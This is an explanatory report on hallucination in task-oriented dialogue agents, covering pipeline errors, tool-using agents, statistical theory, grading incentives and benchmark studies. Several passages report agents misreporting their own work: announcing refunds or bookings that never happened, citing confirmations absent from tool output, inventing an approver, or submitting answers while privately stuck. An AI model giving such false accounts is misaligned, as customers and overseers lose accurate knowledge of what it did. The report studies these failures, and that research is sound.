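# Hallucination in task-oriented dialogue agents, and how selective generation and structured reasoning limit it

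## How task-oriented dialogue agents work and what counts as hallucination in them

A task-oriented dialogue agent is a computer system that talks with a person to complete a specific task, such as booking a table, changing a flight or returning an order. Recent agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. General chatbots use the same models, but a task-oriented agent also works with stored records on a customer's behalf. Customers expect it to give them the address on file, for example, or to actually refund their money.

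Language models sometimes state things they have no grounds for, which researchers call hallucination. In customer service, an agent can give a wrong address, cite a rule the company never made, or report a refund that was never issued. Such statements can enter a conversation at several points, which are easiest to see by following one request from start to finish.

### A restaurant request in the classic pipeline

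MultiWOZ is a collection of more than ten thousand written dialogues that researchers use to test task-oriented systems. In one dialogue, a customer is having trouble finding a restaurant called Prezzo and asks the assistant to locate and describe it. Pan, Cadamuro and Groh trace this request through a pipeline of separate modules in *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*.

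The first module, the domain detector, decides what the request is about. Here it is about restaurants, which determines the instructions for every later step. The state tracker then extracts the slots, which are the pieces of information the task needs, such as a name or a date. The dialogue state is the record of the slots filled so far, and at this point it contains only the name, Prezzo. The system searches its database for matching records and finds one, a moderately priced Italian restaurant at 21–24 Northampton Road, in the west of town. Another module, usually called the "dialogue policy", chooses the action, which in this case is to pass those details on. The response generator puts the chosen action into sentences.

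Pan and colleagues pair each module with a plausible error, and each error does its own kind of damage:

| Step | Correct output | Possible error | What reaches the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain detection | Restaurant | Hotel | The result of a search in the wrong records |
| State tracking | Name: Prezzo | Name: Pizza Restaurant | Details of some other restaurant, or of none |
| Database query | Prezzo's record | None of its own: it returns whatever matches the state | Any earlier error, now with a real address attached |
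| Choice of action | Give name, address, area, food and price | Give the area as east | Directions to the wrong side of town |
| Wording of the reply | A sentence or two with those details | "Sorry, I do not find a restaurant called Prezzo" | A denial that the restaurant exists |

If an early module makes an error, the agent can answer the wrong question even when every later module works perfectly. Engineers call this error accumulation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *DuIVRS-2* as one reason for replacing the modules of a Baidu Maps telephone agent that calls shop owners to check details such as opening hours.

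In *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, Hudeček and Dušek (2023) ran the pipeline with three calls per turn to one general-purpose model, instead of using a separate model for each module. The first call names the domain. The second returns the slots that changed on this turn in a machine-readable format, and a program adds them to the running state and queries the database. They asked only for changes because the models in early trials struggled to list every active slot consistently. The third call writes the reply, with placeholders where the name or address belongs. A model that writes a placeholder cannot get the address itself wrong, though it can still choose the wrong placeholder or add a sentence of its own.

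Older systems, such as the predecessor of Baidu's agent, spoke entirely in fixed templates. Such a system could misunderstand the customer, look up the wrong record and read out the wrong address, but it could hardly invent anything because people had written every sentence it could produce. Systems that write their own sentences can invent more easily. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, warned that replacing the modules with a single model might introduce unsupported names. In their example, a search for a hotel in Hong Kong ends with a recommendation of the Raffles Hotel, which is in Singapore.

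### The same request with tools and a policy document

Many current agents use a single model instead of separate modules. The model receives a set of tools and a policy document containing the operator's rules on what the agent may do and say. A tool call is a structured request to read or change data in another system. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test built around this design. The agent can see the database only through what its tools return. At each step, the model either writes to the customer or makes a tool call, in no fixed order. The retail version has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change data.

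Suppose the Prezzo customer reaches such an agent and, after hearing the address, asks for a table for four on Friday. (τ-bench covers a shop and an airline, so the restaurant tools here are imaginary.) The agent calls a search tool with the restaurant's name, reads the returned record and describes the place. Before booking, it has to follow the policy document, and both policies in τ-bench require the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes from the customer first. The agent then calls the booking tool with the restaurant, day, time and party size, reads the response and reports the outcome.

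The agent no longer has separate modules, but it can still make the same kinds of errors, as well as new ones. It can misreport the record, invent a rule that Prezzo takes no parties of four, fill in seven o'clock when nobody has mentioned a time, book before the customer has agreed, or announce a booking that the tool refused. The tools catch some of these errors. In τ-bench, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile triggers an error message. But the tool that changes flights does not check whether the ticket allows a change. The policy document includes a warning that the agent must check this itself. If the agent skips the check, a disallowed change goes straight into the database.

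Errors accumulate in this design too. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a travel booking in which the agent clicked a payment button and then reported a confirmation message that was not in the tool output. The agent then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen.

### Hallucination and its grounding sources

The standard definition of hallucination, from Ji and colleagues, is generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Whether a task-oriented agent's output is a hallucination therefore depends on what counts as the source. Pan and colleagues list the instructions, the dialogue and the knowledge base. For an agent with tools, the sources are the conversation, the tool results, the policy document and any reference texts the operator supplies. These are its grounding sources, and a hallucination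 is a statement or tool call that they contradict or do not support.

The two halves of that definition match an older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues illustrate it with a record that contains only a hotel's name, Pickwick, and its moderate price range. A reply that puts the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the record. A reply that places the hotel in San Diego is extrinsic because the record neither supports nor rules out that location.

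The hotel may really be in San Diego. Extrinsic additions are sometimes true and even useful, as Ji and colleagues note, and people tolerate them better in casual conversation. An agent that acts for a company has less freedom to make them. Under the retail policy in τ-bench, the agent must not "make up any information or knowledge or procedures" beyond what the user or the tools have provided. By this standard, a true statement is still a hallucination if neither the user nor the tools support it. If Prezzo moved last month and the database has the old address, an agent that repeats that address is wrong but has not hallucinated. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality.

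Whether reported data is grounded also depends on when the agent reports it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, state the condition formally: everything the agent reports at step *t* must appear in tool results received up to step *t*. A guess is therefore ungrounded when the agent tells the customer, even if a later lookup confirms it.

Hallucinations in these agents take five main forms:

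- Invented fact: the agent mentions free parking at Prezzo, and no record or document mentions parking.
- Invented rule or service: the agent insists on two days' notice for a booking, although the policy document has no such rule.
- Invented slot value in a tool call: the agent books for seven o'clock when the customer has given no time.
- Invented tool: the agent calls a tool named "get kyoto travel info" in a system that has no tool of that name.
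- False report of a completed action: the agent announces a refund of $686, and the database has no trace of it.

The Kyoto example comes from *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which also describes an agent that picks the right tool but adds a language setting the tool does not have. A call to a missing tool usually just fails, and the harm depends on what the agent tells the customer next. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes agents that, after a tool breaks down, state a value they never received or make up a reason for withholding it. According to the paper, this happens mostly when nothing in the tool's response marks the call as failed, and agents that get a clear error signal report the failure honestly.

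The refund example comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which calls a false report of a completed action "false success". Its opposite is honest failure, in which the agent admits it cannot do the task or hands the customer over to a person. Both leave the refund unpaid, but the customer knows to try again after an honest failure and has no reason to after being told the money is on its way.

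### Errors that involve no invention

Agents also fail without making anything up. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy document allows only one exchange call per order, so the agent has to collect both items before making the call. The agent that Yao and colleagues describe exchanged one item straight away, so it could no longer exchange the other. This is a selection error, an output that is permitted and well formed but wrong for the situation.

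An agent can also breach policy without saying anything false, for example by processing a return without waiting for the customer to confirm. Cao and colleagues measure separately whether the agent's actions follow the policy document and whether its statements about the policy are accurate.

Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. When ChatGPT filed a request for a taxi to a museum under "attractions", Pan and colleagues counted it as a hallucination, though the label was on the permitted list and the mistake is better described as a selection error. Lin and colleagues also count it as a hallucination when an agent sends elderly diners to a restaurant specialising in very spicy food. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate office software, has a separate category for hallucination, but it classifies requests to non-existent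 functions as selection errors and invented parameters as parameter errors. Two papers can therefore report very different hallucination rates for the same behaviour, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which errors it includes.

A selection error can also produce a false report, as when an agent picks the approved reply "Your table is booked" before making any booking.

### Two meanings of selective generation

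The phrase "selective generation" has two unrelated meanings in the literature. In Baidu's telephone agent, it means that the model picks its reply from a list of valid options, which the prompt supplies along with the conversation so far. This report calls that menu selection. Zhang and colleagues write that their scheme, combined with a reasoning step, "effectively eliminates hallucinations". That is plausible for invented sentences, since the agent cannot offer free parking at Prezzo if no option mentions it, but the claim cannot hold for selection errors, because a menu does not stop the model from choosing the wrong option.

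*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses the same phrase for a system that decides whether to answer at all. The model writes an answer freely, and a second component, the selection function, either releases it or abstains by replacing it with "I don't know". In its simplest form, the selection function releases an answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. A customer service system might instead ask a question or hand over to a person. Abstaining reduces coverage, the share of requests that get an answer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), which uses the phrase in this second sense, describes the trade-off as lower risk in exchange for lower coverage.

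A menu restricts the agent to a set of possible responses. Abstention only limits when the agent answers, so it can still make something up and word it confidently enough to pass the threshold.

### Terms for the methods and for reliability

At Baidu, the menu of options comes from a finite state machine, a map of the permitted steps of a conversation and the user replies that lead from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues built it from the old system by turning each fixed reply template into a state and the replies that shop owners had given over the years into transitions between states.

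Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing anything outside a given format or list of options, which listing the options in a prompt cannot guarantee. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the format or depart from the list. The technique is older than the current models, and Ji and colleagues mention constraints on decoding among the remedies for task-oriented systems.

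Other methods change what the model writes before its reply. Chain of thought is free-form reasoning, which Baidu's agent uses to work out what the shop owner meant before it picks an option. In structured reasoning, the model must instead answer a fixed series of questions, such as which rule covers the request, whether the customer has confirmed, and which tool result contains the address. Neither kind of reasoning is a grounding source, so a booking supported only by the model's own reasoning is ungrounded.

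Tests of these agents often use a simulated customer, a language model that plays the user and follows a hidden script. Because both sides of the conversation vary from run to run, one success says little about the next attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at each task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

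$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, its pass^1 is 3/4, its pass^2 is 1/2 and its pass^4 is 0. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits programming, where a test can pick out the version that works, but a customer gets only one conversation. An agent that succeeds at a task nine times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

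## The statistical theory of why models state things they have no grounds for

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a very large collection, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that its answers score well with human raters and on automatic tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one cause of hallucination for each stage. Pretraining produces false statements as ordinary statistical errors, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing.

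They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so they judge a statement against the world rather than against the agent's grounding sources. This makes little difference when a model answers from memory, but it matters a good deal for an agent that reads its facts from a database.

### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

Imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training text and half of random false ones, in which each statement has to be marked valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the marker, because it assigns a probability to every text: whatever lies above a cut-off counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that marks badly must also write badly, with an error rate of roughly twice its marking error or more. Their Corollary 1 states this as

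$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid texts, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible but false ones, $p$ is the distribution of the training text (which contains no errors) and $\hat{p}$ is the distribution the model has learned. The terms are:

- $\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$, the probability that a text the model writes is false.
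- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, the share of the test that the model marks wrongly when the cut-off is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of texts above the cut-off. It measures how far the model is from calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text.

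The proof covers both kinds of marking error. If the model passes a false text, it gives that text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the model fails some valid texts, let $q$ be their share of the training text, which makes their share of the test $q/2$. About $q$ of a calibrated model's output also falls below the cut-off. At most $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts lie there, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that output, and the rest must be false.

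If a person's birthday never occurs in the training text, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just under the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore marks every date invalid and gets half the test wrong, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. A blind guess is wrong with probability 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

The argument works only if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it so. If a model put too much or too little total probability on the texts above the cut-off, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training should reduce the gap. A model can avoid the bound only by being badly calibrated. One that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches the training text very poorly. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base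 models.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

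A model can memorise the birthdays that appear only once in its training data, so its errors need not fall on them. The singleton rate instead estimates how much the training data leaves out. It relies on a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. With 20% singletons, about a fifth of the birthday statements in further text would concern people who did not appear in the training data. A calibrated model makes such statements about as often as the text does, but it has no way of getting the dates right.

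The full result holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} + \delta \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \left(\frac{2}{m} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where sr is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18%, and more data push the guarantee towards 19.5%. There is little room for a stronger theorem, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate.

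Country capitals fit this account well because they appear constantly in training text and models rarely get them wrong. The account does not explain invented book and article references well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of the argument, concede that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations even though most publications appear in many places. They suspect the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

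### Why later training leaves the errors in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a fair answer containing hallucinations may beat an honest but unhelpful one.

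OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The pass^k measure for agents has the same flaw, since it records a failed attempt whether the agent falsely announces a refund or admits it cannot issue one.

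The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability $c$ can expect

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $c(1-t) - (1-c)t$, which simplifies to $c - t$. Answering therefore pays exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$.

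| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. They want each test question to include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can limit its guessing to questions where a wrong answer is harmless.

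In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When the questions stated no penalty for errors, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy (from 49% to 42% for GPT-5), so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's average score at every penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

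This is good evidence that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look harmful, but weaker evidence about why the models tend to guess, since the experiment did not vary their training. Human ratings may also contribute to that tendency. In a review of the causes, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) notes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and that training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable but less accurate.

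### What a short list of answers changes

Corollary 1 is useless when there are very few possible answers. With one right option and one wrong one, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ equals 1 and wipes out the rest of the bound. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for questions with exactly one right answer and no way to abstain:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

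$C$ is the smallest number of options on any question, and $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest marking error that any model of a given type can reach, whatever the cut-off.

One example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two words before it. A sentence that begins "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", or in "his mind" if it begins with "He". The model predicts the next word from "out of" alone in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the right ending from the wrong one. Its marking error is 1/2, and with two options it gets at least half of the endings wrong.

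An agent that selects its replies from a menu is in much the same position. If it must choose between "Your table is booked" and "That time is not available" after a booking call, but cannot make sense of the tool's response, then by the bound it will be wrong at least half the time. With ten options, it will be wrong at least 90% of the time. Its misunderstanding now leads it to select a wrong reply instead of inventing one. A shorter list reduces the error of a model that chooses blindly, but only a model that can identify the right option will get the error down to zero.

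The theorem also leaves out two cases that matter when designing a menu. A safe reply, such as an offer to fetch a colleague, gives the model a second acceptable choice, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. And if the right reply is missing from the menu, every choice is wrong, no matter how good the model is.

### Claims that hallucination can never be eliminated

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, go much further and call hallucination-free models mathematically impossible. In their main proof, they list all possible models and inputs, then define the "truth" for the first input as something other than the first model's answer, the truth for the second input as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input.

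The proof is valid, but it assumes a world constructed to contradict each model in turn, and facts like Prezzo's opening hours are not constructed that way. Mohsin and colleagues add that every model must fail on infinitely many inputs, but their printed proof of this doesn't work. It chooses the model to contradict at input $k$ with the formula $k \bmod (k+1)$, which always equals $k$, so it selects each model only once. A sequence that includes every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

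They also argue from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a language model were wrong in only finitely many cases, adding a table of the right answers for those cases would produce a program that solves the problem, which is impossible. So any model that must answer yes or no is wrong in infinitely many cases.

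OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI and those who consider hallucinations inevitable mostly disagree about whether declining to answer counts as a failure. For a customer service agent, declining is plainly not the same failure as giving a false answer.

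*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that avoiding every error can require a program to decline some yes-or-no questions that have a settled answer. In a formal theory of arithmetic, no program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. This limit does not apply in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition only, where a program can in principle settle every question.

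Checking whether a restaurant's record mentions parking is even simpler. No theorem of this kind rules out a program that gets it right every time, so agents' errors on such questions need another explanation.

### When the answer is already in front of the agent

Rare facts don't explain well why an agent misreports a tool result either. Prezzo's address may never have appeared in the training text, but that hardly matters once a search tool has returned it. The singleton bound assumes that nothing in the prompt reveals the answer, but a tool result does reveal it. The version of Corollary 1 for prompts still applies in principle. It implies that an agent that cannot tell a faithful reply from an unfaithful one will write unfaithful replies, but it doesn't explain why the agent would fail to tell them apart.

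One possible reason is the poor-model problem. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model reads tokens such as "D" and "EEP" rather than individual letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. V3's error came from how it read a word already in the question, so additional facts would not have fixed it.

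Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, looked at errors of this sort in replies to tool results. Four small open models received a conversation together with the tool's output and wrote the final answer. Other language models then judged the answers and sorted 2,155 faulty ones by their main fault:

| Fault in the reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Left out information the customer needed | 32.7% |
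| Added content the tool result did not support | 29.8% |
| Claimed or offered an action for which there was no tool | 23.3% |
| Contradicted the tool result | 14.2% |

An omission counts as a hallucination here only if it makes the rest of the reply false. Excluding omissions, about 44% of the faults were additions, 35% were invented capabilities and 21% were contradictions. The models therefore misreported the data less often than they added something they had no grounds for. These models were small and each conversation had a single tool call, so the proportions may well differ in larger agents.

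Longer tool outputs are harder for agents to read. *FAMA* (2026), a study of agents built on open models, describes agents that fail to pick out the right value from earlier tool responses, typically when those responses are large or poorly structured. *Orbit AI* (2026) reports that, in a test of a workplace assistant, an agent called the task-list tool and then denied that a document-export task existed, although the database listed the task and its owner. This is a single case, but it closely resembles that of the agent that denies Prezzo exists.

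Agents sometimes fail to look up an answer they could get with one tool call. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that accept a customer's vague account of a faulty device instead of running the available diagnostic tool. The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out the options of using a tool and asking the customer a question. Both are usually easy in a conversation, so guessing is harder to justify for an agent than for a student in an exam.

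The pressure to answer, by contrast, carries over fully to agents. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. In an example from *Orbit AI*, an agent running on a Llama model was asked who had approved a press release, and it made up an approval by "Omar" with a date and time. The plain model, without the agent's tools, declined to answer and received no credit under the test's marking scheme.

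In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pressure inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the scores a model gives to possible openings just before it writes its first word, and subtracted the best score for an opening that abstains from the best score for one that answers. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain. In two of the three question sets, the questions came with a text that sometimes lacked the needed information, much like a tool result without the requested field.

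Averaged across models, the difference favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41%. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models carried some signal that information was missing. The parts of the network that promote answering acted in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations are failures of control, not knowledge. That may be too strong for individual cases, since a signal present on average may have been absent when a model answered wrongly. But a small add-on classifier that read the same internal activity made the choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurate, so that activity contained at least some usable information about when to abstain that the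 models had not acted on.

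## Laboratory studies of where in the agent hallucinations arise

Statistical theory explains why models make errors, but not which step of an agent produces them or what triggers them. To find out, experimenters test one step at a time, or change one condition, such as whether a tool works, and hold the rest fixed.

### Error rates along an early pipeline

In 2024, Pan and colleagues measured hallucination separately in each module of the classic pipeline. They took 500 samples from MultiWOZ, 100 each about restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions, and had ChatGPT do the work of all four modules. Three people labelled every output, and the majority decided whether it contained a hallucination.

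| Module | Hallucinated outputs | Rate | A real error by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain detector | 30 | 6.0% | Files a taxi request under attractions |
| State tracker | 85 | 17.0% | Records the museum Kettle's Yard as an area of town |
| Choice of action | 144 | 28.8% | Recommends Middle Eastern food after the search found no such restaurant |
| Wording of the reply | 88 | 17.6% | Offers guesthouses with free wifi instead of asking which area the customer wants |

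The Kettle's Yard error shows how a mistake spreads. The customer wanted a museum in the west of town and then asked for the area, phone number and address of Kettle's Yard. ChatGPT dropped the west and put "Kettles yard" in the area slot. No area has that name, so a search with that state would find nothing. The later modules also see the conversation and might notice the mismatch, but if they report the search result faithfully, they will wrongly tell the customer that the museum doesn't exist.

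In the examples that Pan and colleagues print, each module receives correct input from the one before it, so the rates seem to exclude inherited errors. If errors at the four steps were independent, all four would be right in only about 46% of cases. Pan and colleagues attribute the high rate for actions to the number of things an action must agree with, namely the instructions, the conversation, the state and the search result. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the complexity of the input. Their count includes selection errors, and ChatGPT was a much weaker model than those in use now, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

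They also trained a small classifier to detect hallucinations and compared it with GPT-4 on the same 500 outputs. The classifier correctly judged 95.9% of domains, 82.7% of states, 70.1% of actions and 81.4% of replies, and GPT-4 did worse on everything except actions. A detector that called every output correct would have scored 94.0%, 83.0%, 71.2% and 82.4%. Outside domain detection, neither model beat that baseline.

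### Checking a dialogue against its database

Labruna and Magnini (2024), in *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*, proposed checking a dialogue's consistency as a constraint satisfaction problem. In such a problem, each blank, or variable, has a list of possible values, and rules limit how the values may combine. The variables are all the places where the dialogue mentions a slot value or a number of matching records, and most of the possible values come from the database.

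Their running example has a database of three restaurants in the centre: Taberna (Spanish, cheap), Espana (Spanish, moderate) and Beirut (Lebanese, cheap). A customer asks for Spanish food. The system replies that there are three Spanish restaurants and, when the customer asks for a cheap one, suggests Beirut. The method applies six kinds of constraint:

- A value must fit its slot, so "north" cannot be a type of food.
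- Repeated mentions of the same slot value must agree across the dialogue.
- Values of the same type within one sentence must differ, so a list cannot offer Italian twice.
- If the dialogue denies that any record matches, the database must contain none.
- If the dialogue implies that a match exists, the database must contain at least one.
- If the dialogue gives a number of matches, the database must contain exactly that many.

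A program called a solver works out every combination of values that satisfies all the constraints, and the dialogue passes if its own values form one of them. This dialogue fails because "three" is the wrong number and "Lebanese" conflicts with the earlier requests for Spanish food. The solver then finds the closest valid combination, which would change "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna". The sentence about Beirut matches the database, so checking that sentence alone would miss the problem.

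*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) tested the method on 108 MultiWOZ dialogues, half of which had been corrupted by changing slot values at random. With human annotations to identify the variables, the solver classified 91.6% of the dialogues correctly. When it checked each turn separately, accuracy fell to 79.0%. With GPT-4o identifying the variables, accuracy was 75.9%, against 50% for guessing. This last result matters most for a live system, which has no human annotator. Most of the errors with GPT-4o came from its reading of the dialogue rather than from the constraints.

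The 75.9% figure may overstate how well the method works, because the solver had helped remove faulty dialogues before the test (about 10% of the originals), and random changes may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes. The method also misses anything that is neither a slot value nor a count. For example, the solver cannot check an offer of free parking if the database has no slot for parking, and it cannot detect an invented cancellation rule or a false booking confirmation.

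Both papers also gave models dialogues with the values blanked out and asked them to fill the gaps from the database. In the 2024 paper, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced a fully consistent dialogue in 15% of 131 cases. In the 2026 paper, GPT-4o and o1 did so in 14% of 950. Labruna and colleagues conclude that the inconsistencies mainly concern the database, but dropping every database constraint raised the success rate only to 23%, so most dialogues also failed on something else. The task is also unlike customer service, because the customer's own requests are blanked out too, and in 56 of the 131 dialogues from 2024 no set of values from the database could satisfy every constraint.

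### Guessing instead of asking

Lin and colleagues' survey sorts the causes of agent hallucination by the stage at which they act: understanding the goal and planning, executing the plan, perceiving the results, remembering them, and communicating with other agents. The earliest cause it lists is an incomplete request.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, built 300 tasks around such gaps, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five gaps that an agent cannot fill by searching or by a lucky guess. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question is about one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the missing information. Otherwise, the colleague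 replies only that the question is irrelevant.

The tasks themselves are within the models' reach, as the results with all the information supplied at the start show. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps that it found when it had to ask:

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, must ask | Share of gaps found | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Share of gaps found |
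|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

An agent fails a task if it leaves even one gap unfilled, so the drop in solved tasks is steeper than the shortage of questions that causes it. The simulated colleague is also stricter than a real one, who would probably try to answer a vague question. Still, the better models left about 40% of the gaps in the query tasks unfilled, and the GPT models left more than three quarters unfilled.

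When they failed, the GPT models mostly acted on a false belief and rarely detected that anything was missing, whereas Claude often did. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude's reasoning stated that it was stuck, but it still submitted an answer. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that small models carry a signal that information is missing but don't act on it.

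Claude found 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Many gaps become visible only once the work has started, so telling an agent to ask all its questions at the beginning would not help much. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for each useful question and penalising it for each irrelevant one, and it got better at asking questions and solving tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa.

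None of these tasks is a conversation with a customer. In such a conversation, the corresponding mistake is to book a table at Prezzo for seven o'clock when the customer has not mentioned a time, even though asking takes one short message.

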